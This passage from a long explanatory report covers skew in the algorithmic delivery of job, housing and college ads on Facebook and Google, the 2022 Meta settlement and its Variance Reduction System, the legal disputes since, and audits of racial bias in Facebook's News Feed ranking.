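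The tests with transparent pictures show that viewers' reactions to the ad cannot fully explain the skew, and the tests with the "reach" objective show that it occurs even when the advertiser does not ask for likely applicants. But neither shows what the model learned from, which could have been past visits to Domino's pages, responses to earlier Domino's ads, or the behaviour of people who resembled previous applicants.

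Even a perfectly accurate model could produce a skew. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, list real differences in how often groups respond to ads as a separate cause, alongside predicted relevance and competition between advertisers. If men click on an ad more often than women, a system designed to get clicks will do better by showing it to more men. Like the base rates in the COMPAS dispute, these differences in response rates can explain a disparity without settling whether it is acceptable.

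The remedy depends on the cause of the skew. If predictions create it, Facebook could stop using them for job ads. If women cost more to reach, the skew from that cost would remain even without the predictions. Ali and colleagues suggested that platforms might show some ads to a random sample of the target audience, with or without regard to market prices. A random sample that ignored prices would address both causes, but someone would have to pay for the more expensive views.

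### Google Search and political ads

Corpus and Koenecke studied real Google Search ads for an American state agency's website, which offered advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally because women owned fewer businesses in the state. In 2024 it ran two campaigns that differed only in whether Google's software tried to maximise clicks or further activity on the website. Among users whose sex Google had inferred, men accounted for 55.0% of the views in the campaign aimed at clicks and 48.6% in the other.

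Since the two campaigns had the same ads, keywords and budgets, the difference suggests that the choice of objective affected delivery. The 55% figure is harder to interpret by itself, because Google shows these ads to people who search for certain words, and more men than women may have searched for business terms. The researchers could not isolate the cause, but men did click more often in the campaign that maximised clicks, which could have led Google's software to show them the ads more often.

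In early 2025 they tried to correct the skew by giving men and women separate campaigns with equal budgets. Spending in the clicks campaign became almost exactly equal, but men still accounted for 52.2% of views because it cost more to show the ad to women. This result, from another platform years later, supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

Separate campaigns missed everyone whose sex Google had not inferred, a group that may include more non-binary and poor people. Google did not let the agency target this group alone, so the researchers also tested campaigns that combined it with either men or women. These cost less than the single-sex campaigns, but men still accounted for 54.7% of the views in the clicks version, compared with 55.0% originally, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers still considered this a useful compromise between cost and skew. Employers,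 landlords and lenders in the United States could not use either approach, because platforms forbid them to target by sex.

Language, like sex, can affect who sees public information. Corpus and Koenecke noted that an earlier study had found that ads for a food-assistance programme in California consistently reached too few Spanish speakers. A public agency may therefore need to check for differences by language in who sees its ads, even when they are not for jobs or housing.

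Researchers have also looked for skew in ads they did not buy. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) used Meta's public library of political ads, which gives a rough breakdown of each ad's audience. This avoids relying on artificial test ads, but the library omits auction prices and users' responses. The researchers accounted for many differences in content and targeting, and acknowledged that their data could not establish algorithmic bias or its cause. Their conclusion that delivery has a central role in political exposure "beyond advertisers' explicit intent" is therefore stronger than the evidence allows. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used paired ads again to test how well Meta's correction worked.

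## The 2022 Meta settlement and the legal disputes since

Facebook's settlement with civil rights groups in March 2019 changed whom advertisers could target with housing ads, but not how Facebook chose which of those people saw the ads. A week later, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with discrimination in both the targeting and the delivery of housing ads. That charge led to a 2022 settlement in which Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, agreed to correct the skew in its delivery of housing ads.

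### From the charge to the settlement

HUD issued its *Charge of Discrimination* on 28 March 2019, after a seven-month investigation. The charge partly concerned targeting tools, including a button for excluding men or women and a map on which advertisers could draw a red line around areas to exclude.

In the newer part of its case, on ad delivery, HUD alleged that Facebook used sex and close proxies for other protected traits to decide who saw a housing ad and what the advertiser paid for it. The proxies included which pages people visited, where they went and what they bought. HUD argued that software that groups people by such habits will inevitably recreate groups defined by race or sex, and will then work just like an advertiser who excludes them on purpose. It also cited Facebook's explanation, on a help page, that the system would spend more of a budget on men if men were cheaper to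 reach.

HUD alleged that some housing ads had reached audiences of tens of thousands that were nearly all men or nearly all women, but it did not say how common this was. No court ruled on the claims. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the case, which gave the Justice Department 30 days to sue. The department and Facebook then agreed to extend the deadline while they negotiated, which took three years.

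The Justice Department filed its complaint against Meta and the settlement on the same day, 21 June 2022. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described it as the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act (*United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2022). The complaint alleged disparate impact, and also disparate treatment because Meta's algorithms used protected traits.

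Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, while denying any wrongdoing. Meta took in about that much revenue every 30 seconds that year. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, to give the department 30 days to object to any new targeting option for those ads, and to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). In return, the government promised not to sue over the same allegations while the agreement lasted.

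The settlement did not specify how well the VRS had to work. If the two sides had not agreed on targets, the whole settlement would have lapsed and the government could have gone back to court. They agreed on them in January 2023, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta (2023) explained that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad, even if the advertiser could not target by sex, age or postcode. The VRS therefore adjusts the ad's delivery while it is running, and does not change the audience the advertiser chose. To do this, it compares the people who see the ad with the people who could have seen it.

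The comparison starts with the eligible ratio, which is each group's share of all the ads that eligible people saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days:

$$\text{eligible ratio}_g=\frac{\text{ads of any kind shown to eligible people in group } g}{\text{ads of any kind shown to all eligible people}}$$

Suppose a landlord's ad is open to 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Over the past month, the women saw 300 ads each and the men saw 200. Women account for 300,000 of the 500,000 ad views, so the eligible ratio is 60% for women and 40% for men. Women are half of the eligible people, but their target is 60% because they spend more time where Meta shows ads.

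The delivery ratio is each group's share of the ad's impressions. An impression is one showing of the ad to one person, so someone who sees it three times accounts for three impressions. If Meta shows the landlord's ad 450 times to women and 550 times to men, the delivery ratio is 45% for women and 55% for men.

The settlement's "variance" (a different thing from the variance in statistics textbooks) is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

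$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g\left|\text{eligible ratio}_g-\text{delivery ratio}_g\right|$$

For the landlord's ad, this is ½(|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15, or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the impressions, or 150, from men to women to match the eligible ratio. The formula halves the sum because moving one impression narrows the gap for both sexes.

Meta takes sex from users' profiles. For race it makes the same calculation with four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other), but it has to estimate who belongs to each. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that combines how common a surname is in each group with how many members of each group live in a postcode. Suppose 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a postcode contains three in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and one in every 100,000 of its white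 residents. Someone with that surname and postcode has a probability of being Black of

$$\frac{0.4\times 3}{0.4\times 3+0.6\times 1}=\frac{1.2}{1.8}=67\%$$

Meta uses a threshold of 50%, so it would count this person as Black. The method is more likely to misclassify a Black person with a common surname in a mostly white suburb. The VRS can correct a racial skew only as far as the estimates capture it. Meta adds random noise to the totals and does not store an estimate of anyone's race.

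In the last step, the VRS changes the bids in Meta's ad auctions. Suppose the landlord's ad is worth 10 cents in a woman's auction and a competing ad is worth 15. If the VRS multiplies the landlord's bid by 1.6, the ad is worth 16 cents (leaving aside the quality score) and wins. The VRS can also lower bids for people in a group that has seen the ad too often. A machine-learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the person who would see the ad. Meta does not give the model the person's race or sex, but the summary presumably carries much of the same information, or the model could not choose correctly. The VRS therefore seems to correct the skew using proxies for race and sex, which also helped to cause it.

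The targets apply to the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 10% or 5%, which the parties called coverage. They rose in stages during 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, the share within 10% by estimated race had to reach 72.2% by April and 81.0% by December. Slightly lower targets applied when ads with 300 to 1,000 impressions were included, and none applied to ads with fewer than 300. There was no limit on how skewed an ad could be if it fell outside the 10% and 5% thresholds.

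### What Guidehouse checked

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm. Guidehouse's March 2024 report found that Meta had met every target, and so did its October report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
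|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex within 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex within 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race within 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race within 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the total number of impressions by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from these totals, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It did not receive records of individual users or impressions. To test how Meta produced the totals, Guidehouse invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, asked Meta to process them, and compared the results with its own. This was a sensible check on the method, but it could not reveal an error in Meta's counts of real impressions.

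The reviews found one fault. Meta measures an eligible audience from a sample, normally of 6,000 people, and in late 2023 many samples were too small. Guidehouse considered 385 people enough, because that gives a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin is loose for a test with thresholds of 5% and 10%, although a full sample is accurate to about 1.3 points. In October 2024 Guidehouse applied a stricter check that counted ads with doubtful samples or large gaps in their data as failures, and Meta still met every target.

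Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) cited these reports as verification that the VRS had met the agreed standard. The reports do establish this, based on Meta's data, but coverage figures alone do not show how much the VRS improved delivery, because some ads would have been within the thresholds without it.

### Gaps in the terms

Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova published the first independent test of the VRS, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Before running any ads, they looked for ways Meta could meet the targets without helping many people.

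The targets are based on impressions rather than people. If Meta shows an ad for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half of the impressions go to women. If the eligible ratio is also 50%, the variance is zero, even though only one woman has seen the ad.

Each ad also counts equally, whether it has 2,000 impressions or two million. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. To gauge the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes rough audience figures. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Impressions may be distributed differently among housing ads, and the researchers had no evidence that Meta favours small ads in this way. Guidehouse had the impression counts needed to check, and the researchers recommended that it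 do so. They also suggested separate targets for large and small advertisers.

Finally, the settlement does not forbid Meta from closing a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that would otherwise see it more. Philosophers call this levelling down. If 600 men and 400 women would have seen an ad, cutting the number of men to 400 balances the audience without showing the ad to any more women.

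### Testing the VRS with paired ads

To measure the effect of the VRS, Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two public universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20, aimed at equal numbers of Black and white men and women on North Carolina's voter roll. They ran each pair three times to test for differences by sex and three times for race, making 36 pairs in total.

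The VRS had a large effect on variance by race. All 18 ads tested for race had a variance above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and 15 of them fell below 5%. Variance by sex needed less correction, since 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without the VRS. If housing ads are similar, part of Meta's high coverage by sex may have little to do with the VRS.

The researchers did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average audience of their own VRS ads instead. This makes the result partly circular, because ads are likely to be close to their own average even if Meta aimed for the wrong ratio. The test gives stronger evidence that ads for products as different as golf and hair care reached racially similar audiences once the VRS was on.

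On average, the VRS ads reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. Because the budgets were equal, these figures largely reflect the same result. The example of the landlord's ad suggests how this could happen, since raising a bid to win a more expensive auction uses up money that would otherwise have won several cheaper ones. The two versions of each ad ran on different random audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. Rival advertisers may therefore have affected some pairs, but they are unlikely to explain a pattern across 36 pairs.

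The researchers found levelling down in tests of the hair-product ad, which Meta tended to show to Black women. In four of six tests, the VRS version reached fewer people in both of the groups they compared. Advertisers could not see this happening, because Meta does not tell them how the VRS has changed their bids or costs.

Meta had volunteered to extend the VRS from housing to job and credit ads, and it planned to add insurance and other financial products in 2025. The VRS seems to have had less effect on job and credit ads than on housing ads. The hair-product ad's audience was 60 to 65% Black with no label, 43 to 44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55 to 60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. These results come from one ad with three repetitions, and the ad was not for a job. Meta never published targets for job and credit ads, so there is no official standard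 to check them against.

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 equally between four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. (HUD had alleged in 2019 that Facebook might not deliver an ad at all to a group it expected to ignore it. These campaigns had no such trouble, though they were not for housing.)

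The experiment shows that reducing skew can cost less than it did under the VRS, but Meta could not easily replace the VRS with split budgets. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and landlords are not allowed to target ads by sex or race. Meta would have to divide the audience for them by sorting individual users by estimated race, which it designed the VRS to avoid. A court might well see this sorting as disparate treatment.

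The researchers suggested another option, which is to let users opt out of Meta's predictions by turning off "relevance" for housing, job and credit ads. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a paper for the nonprofit Upturn, recommended asking users which opportunities they want to see. Neither proposal alone would deal with the higher price of showing ads to some groups.

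When the court's oversight ended on 27 June 2026, so did Meta's duty under the settlement to run the VRS, meet the targets and pay for a reviewer. The agreement has no rules for the period afterwards, so Meta may keep the system, weaken it or switch it off, as it always could for job and credit ads. Outsiders can still repeat the paired test, but that test covers only a few dozen ads, whereas Guidehouse received figures for every housing ad with at least 300 impressions.

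### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The settlement did not cover ads for colleges. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., sued Meta over these ads in the city's Superior Court. The group's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users. The evidence comes from the paired college ads that Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ran in 2023 and 2024.

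The group relied on two local laws. The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids businesses open to the public from denying anyone the full and equal enjoyment of their services because of race. A consumer protection law forbids misleading claims, and the group argued that Meta misled users by saying it chose ads for relevance without mentioning that race played a part.

Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the group had shown neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. On 24 July, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams rejected every argument. She held that to claim disparate impact under the Human Rights Act, a plaintiff must identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. She found that the group had done this by naming the delivery algorithm as the practice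 and the different mix of college ads as the disparity.

At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish that Meta discriminated. Proving the case will be harder. The college study could not identify the cause of the skew. If the court keeps treating the whole algorithm as one practice, the group may not need to know the cause for its disparate-impact claim, but it will need to know more for its claim that Meta steers ads because of users' race. As the case proceeds, the group can ask the court to compel Meta to hand over internal records, an option outside researchers have not had. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing.

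### Immunity for other people's content

Meta's broadest defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which says that an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, for example, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. Meta argued that it could not be liable for the ads either, because colleges had written them.

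Judge Williams held that the immunity covers only harms that come from the content itself. The Equal Rights Center objected to Meta's choice of who saw the ads, not to anything in them. Meta would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads, but Williams rejected the argument that this made the colleges' content the source of the harm.

The opposing argument is that choosing what to show to whom is what publishers do. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a suit by victims of Hamas attacks and their families, a federal appeals court held that Facebook was still acting as a publisher when its algorithms matched content to users. Another appeals court took a similar view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), brought by the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 church shooting in Charleston. A third disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech,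 for which it has no immunity. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without doing so.

The college case differs from the first two in what the plaintiffs object to. In the earlier cases, they blamed Facebook for spreading violent or racist material, and without that material they would have had no complaint. An ad for a state university is harmless, and a Black user's complaint is that Meta did not show it to them. A California appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), where a 48-year-old woman claimed that her age and sex had kept her from seeing ads for life insurance. But neither that ruling nor Judge Williams's binds federal courts on the meaning of Section 230, and Meta has continued to use the defence. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that in July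 2026 Meta was disputing the scope of the immunity with the Consumer Federation of America in a suit over scam ads.

### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

European law has a close equivalent of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, and two public equality bodies applied it to Facebook in 2025. Both cases arose from tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which bought job ads without targeting either sex and found that Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women.

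In February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had unlawfully distinguished between men and women when showing job ads to Dutch users. It held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this. In October France's Défenseur des droits, an independent official who handles discrimination complaints, concluded that Facebook's delivery of job ads indirectly discriminated by sex, and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta disagreed with the French decision.

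Neither body can force Meta to change its software, though a court may take their findings into account. The decisions matter partly because European discrimination law can shift the burden of proof. Once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must show that there was none or that it had a good justification. A few paired ads can be enough to shift that burden, and a company that keeps its algorithm secret will find it hard to meet. The VRS may also make it harder for Meta to argue that it can do nothing about discrimination, at least by sex, which users report themselves.

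### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review existing court agreements that relied on the doctrine, and begin repealing the regulations that supported it.

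In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The repeal affects risk scores more than ads, because the department's grants go to police forces, courts and prisons. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private citizens could not sue under those rules, so only the government could enforce them, and the repeal ends federal enforcement against disparate impact in those institutions.

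In housing, by contrast, the Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. The doctrine therefore does not depend on HUD's own disparate-impact regulations, which the department proposed to remove in January 2026. Zheliabovskii reported in 2026 that a Justice Department opinion had since called the theory unconstitutional. That opinion may guide the government's own lawyers, but the statute stands unless the courts strike it down or Congress repeals it.

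Supporters of the retreat argue that civil rights laws should forbid treating people differently, and that liability for unequal results encourages employers to do so. An employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results may start hiring by race to avoid it. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) and warned that the doctrine would sooner or later conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The VRS gives the argument some force, because Meta satisfied the government by estimating its users' race and changing its bids until the audience had roughly the right racial make-up. Supporters also object that a disparity can arise from causes a company does not control, such as other advertisers' bids.

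Defenders reply that the law does not require equal results. A company can justify a practice that serves a legitimate need, and in the 2015 housing case the Court required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. It also warned against remedies that amount to racial quotas. The VRS aimed to match an ad's audience to the mix of people the advertiser had made eligible to see it, and allowed a fifth of ads to miss that target for race. Whether that is a quota is arguable, but it is much looser than requiring a fixed number of Black viewers.

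Their other argument, about evidence, seems stronger for software. An advertiser who ticks a box to exclude Black people leaves a record of his intent. A model that learns from millions of clicks has no intent to discover, and its owner may not have looked at the results by race. If plaintiffs must prove intent, a company could be safer not checking. Defenders add that the doctrine sometimes exposes deliberate discrimination that nobody would admit to, as many people suspected of Duke Power's tests in Griggs. The constitutional objection will remain until the Supreme Court takes it up, but giving up the doctrine would probably put most of the skew in ad delivery beyond the reach of federal law.

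Private plaintiffs can still sue under the housing and employment statutes, but suits over ads are difficult because people rarely know about an ad they did not see. HUD could open an investigation without waiting for a victim to come forward, which is how the Meta case began. With federal agencies unwilling to do this, enforcement depends largely on states, cities and groups that can afford to run their own tests. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, a Brookings article by a former employee of one of the organisations behind the suit, called the D.C. ruling a model for using state law in this way. This option may not remain available everywhere, because the executive order also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

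## Ranking posts: the audits of Facebook's News Feed and Twitter's timeline

Social media companies rank ordinary posts with much the same kind of prediction that Facebook uses to deliver ads. Nobody bids to have these posts shown, so the price of reaching women or Black users cannot explain a gap in who sees them. Researchers proved the skew in ad delivery by buying pairs of ads. They can't use that method on other people's posts, so they had to look at users' screens, build a feed of their own, or work for the platform.

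The most detailed outside study found that Facebook ranked posts by people of a user's own race slightly higher than other posts the user wanted to see just as much. Twitter's staff, who had far more data but did not know anyone's race, found only a very weak link between an area's Black population and how widely Twitter showed posts by users there.

### How platforms rank a feed

A user who opens Facebook has more posts waiting than he will ever read. For each one, a model estimates how likely he is to like it, comment on it or share it, based on what he and other people have done before. The platform gives each reaction a weight, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first:

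$$\text{score}=w_1\Pr(\text{like})+w_2\Pr(\text{comment})+w_3\Pr(\text{share})+\dots$$

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.3. Another with a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.4, so it ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to react to it at all. Real formulas have more terms, and companies change them often. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) cites a New York Times report that TikTok's formula combined predicted likes, predicted comments and predicted watch time.

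The order of posts matters because people read from the top and many stop early. Someone who reads only ten posts won't see the one ranked 50th.

### From quick reactions to a biased ranking

Agan and colleagues, a team of economists and behavioural scientists, doubted that people always react to what they want to see, as platforms that rank posts this way assume. People scroll fast and hit "like" without much thought, and psychologists have found in many studies that snap decisions are more prejudiced than slow ones. A white user might value a Black friend's posts as much as anyone's if he stopped to consider them, yet scroll past them a little more often. A model trained only on his scrolling would then predict that he is less interested in them.

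The researchers wrote this down as a formula for the chance that a user reacts to a post:

$$\Pr(\text{reaction})=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}},\qquad v=u\,(1-b\,g)$$

Here *u* is how much the user would value the post on reflection, *g* is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people choose in a hurry. (Taken literally, the formula lowers the chance of a reaction only when *u* is positive, which means a post with a better than even chance of one. For less appealing posts it would raise the chance. The argument needs only the general idea that haste adds a penalty.)

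Ranking can enlarge a small bias. If users react to 18% of posts by people in their own group and 17% of posts by others, a model with no other information about the posts will rank every own-group post above every other post. Real models use much more information, so a small group difference will mostly affect the order of posts that would otherwise score about the same. The model is also trained on many users' behavior, so an unbiased user can get a feed shaped by other users' biases.

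### The laboratory experiments

Agan and colleagues first tested the idea on a task they controlled completely. They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of 42, and promised them a link to watch one. Each film came with a real review and a recommender's name, such as "Darnell P." or "Meredith H.". The researchers assigned the names at random, so film quality could not explain a preference for one kind of name. They counted a recommender as own-group if the name suggested the participant's race or sex.

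Half the participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The others had five minutes, were warned that this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The time pressure was mild in practice. The hurried group took 3.8 minutes on average and the other group 5.7, but several people in the hurried group complained that the clock made them anxious.

The researchers then trained one ranking model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. They had both models rank films for the same people, whose choices had not been used to train either model. They repeated the experiment with 753 white men, for whom it is simpler to say who belongs to the same group.

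| | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | About 1 place |
| First experiment, hurried | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| White men, unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| White men, hurried | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

The first experiment supports the theory. Hurried people favoured their own group more, and the model trained on them did too. (The paper's regression gives the unhurried advantage as 0.9 points rather than 1.4. Neither figure is significant at the usual threshold.)

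The second experiment is harder to interpret. Agan and colleagues read it as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too faint to detect in people's choices, because a model averages away much of the noise in individual decisions. But the hurried men favoured their own group no more than the unhurried ones did, so it is not clear what the model trained on their choices had learned. A few hundred people's choices contain accidental patterns, which a model can learn as readily as it learns a prejudice. It will then apply such a pattern to every user. The resulting bias in its ranking is easy to detect and has real effects, but it does not show that the people the model learned from were biased.

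In 2025 Agan registered a larger version, again with white men. The plan is to test 1,600 participants with a five-minute limit and another 1,600 with a one-minute limit. The entry had no results when it was last updated that July.

A third experiment tested how people choose from a biased list. The researchers gave 757 more white men five minutes each to choose films, which were listed either in random order or in the order set by the model trained on hurried men. The model put own-group recommendations about eight places higher, roughly the same boost it gave to films in the participant's favourite genre. The share of chosen films with an own-group recommender was 82% with the random order and 89% with the model's. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", because the model makes an outsider's post less visible and the reader's own bias then counts against it too.

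### The audit of Facebook's News Feed

To test whether Facebook's feed behaved like the film rankings, the team interviewed 662 American users over Zoom between March and October 2020. Each user logged in to Facebook, shared their screen and scrolled through the first 60 posts that were not ads. They rated how much they wanted to see each post by a person rather than a company, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). For each rated post, the interviewer noted its position and the apparent race of the person who posted it.

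This produced 28,747 posts. On average, posts by people of the user's own race appeared in position 28.8, and posts by everyone else in position 30.0. After adjusting for how much the user wanted to see each post, own-race posts appeared 1.19 positions higher, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

A difference of one place in sixty is small, but it looks larger at the top of the feed, where 19.2% of own-race posts made the first ten, compared with 16.9% of the others. A user who reads only ten posts is therefore 12% less likely to see a given post by someone of another race than one by someone of their own. The gap was also large relative to the effect of users' stated preferences. A post that scored one standard deviation higher on the user's own scale ranked only 1.7 places higher. Own-race posts from the quarter that users wanted least ranked about as high as other-race posts from the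 next quarter up.

The weak link between ratings and rank might mean that Facebook was poor at giving people what they wanted, or that a hurried rating on a seven-point scale is a poor measure of what they wanted. If the ratings are a poor measure, users may have been more interested in posts by people of their own race even though it doesn't show in their ratings. Random error would not hide such a preference, because it would average out over thousands of posts. The ratings show no such preference, as the top quarter of them contained 25.1% of own-race posts and 24.9% of the others.

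Users could also have hidden a preference to avoid seeming prejudiced, but they did not know the study was about race. The team asked 50 of them what they thought its purpose was, and none mentioned race. The gap could also arise because people like what their relatives post, and relatives are mostly of the same race. But in a subsample where users said how they knew each person, the gap was about the same for people outside the family, at 1.16 places.

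The study cannot exclude other explanations. Facebook might boost posts by people with whom a user often exchanges messages, and those people may more often be of the user's own race. This would still be a disparate impact, but it would come from the pattern of people's friendships rather than from careless scrolling. More than a third of the posts were made in Facebook groups, whose members need not be friends. The audit also covers only posts that reached the first 60, so the ranks would not show whether Facebook had left out more posts by people of other races.

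The sample was unusual too. Users were 27 years old on average, about two-thirds were women, about 40% were Asian and only 9% were Black. Weighting the results to match the US population hardly changed the estimate but doubled its uncertainty. The interviewers judged race from what they could see on the screen. Their judgements of the users' race matched what the users reported in 85% of cases, but may have been less reliable for people in small profile pictures. Random mistakes in judging race would normally make the gap look smaller than it was.

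The evidence that the double penalty occurs on Facebook is weaker than the evidence for the gap in ranks. The team recorded the ten posts that each of about 100 users had most recently liked or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 59.9% of these, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see. The three percentages probably do not have the same basis, because people of the user's own race had also written 60% of all the personal posts in the main sample, about the same share as among the posts users reacted to. This weakens the evidence that the bias grows at each step.

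### Friend suggestions and the repeat in India

The theory predicts less bias where people choose more carefully. For comparison, the researchers used People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post. The team had 436 of the American users rate how familiar they found each person in their first 60 suggestions.

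Agan and colleagues detected no gap here. In the unweighted sample, among people equally familiar to the user, those of the user's own race ranked 0.24 places lower. That difference is well within the range of chance, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.2 places. When they weighted the sample to match the US population, the estimate became an advantage of 0.35 places with a margin of error of nearly 0.9, so a gap as large as the one in News Feed remains possible.

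Even a firm difference between the two lists would not prove that haste caused it. News Feed ranks posts from people and pages a user is already connected to, while the other list ranks people the user has not yet added, probably with much more weight on mutual friends. The researchers also had to adjust for different things in each list, because wanting to see a post is different from recognising a face. They call the comparison suggestive and acknowledge that it isolates haste less cleanly than their experiments do.

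The researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India, Facebook's largest market, and studied religion instead of race. Interviewers inferred whether people were Hindu or Muslim from their names, which differ between the two groups much more clearly than faces do. Among the 183 users with usable feed data, posts by people of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher than other posts the user preferred equally, with a margin of error of about 0.8. Their chance of reaching the first ten places did not differ significantly. The audit again detected no gap in friend suggestions, though with so few users it could have missed one of up to 0.8 places.

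Two very different divisions produced nearly the same gap, which makes an explanation specific to American race relations less likely. However, the Indian sample was even younger, at 23 on average, and its estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be anywhere from a third of a place to nearly two places.

### How an equal preference produces unequal reach

The audit measured whether Facebook favoured posts from a user's own group, whichever group that was. It did not report separately how widely Facebook showed posts by Black or Muslim users. Favouring each user's own group disadvantages a small group more than a large one, even when the preference applies equally to everyone, because most of a small group's potential readers belong to other groups.

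In a hypothetical network of 1,000 users, 800 belong to Group A and 200 to Group B, and everyone has the same number of friends. The feed shows a post to 60% of the author's friends in the author's group and 50% of those in the other.

| | Author | Friends in the author's own group | Friends who see the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendships ignore group | Group A | 80% | 58% |
| Friendships ignore group | Group B | 20% | 52% |
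| Friendships partly follow group | Group A | 90% | 59% |
| Friendships partly follow group | Group B | 60% | 56% |

If people choose friends regardless of group, an author in Group B has six percentage points less reach than one in Group A. If people mostly befriend their own group, as Americans do, the gap shrinks to three points. It would disappear if nobody had friends in the other group, or if the groups were the same size. So the disparity is largest for minority members with the most friends outside their group.

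Agan and colleagues proposed two remedies. A platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of post they react to less than their answers would suggest, and rank those kinds higher for everyone. This would not require knowing anyone's race. Without a survey, the platform could compare quick reactions, such as pausing over a post, with slower ones, such as writing a comment, and correct for the difference.

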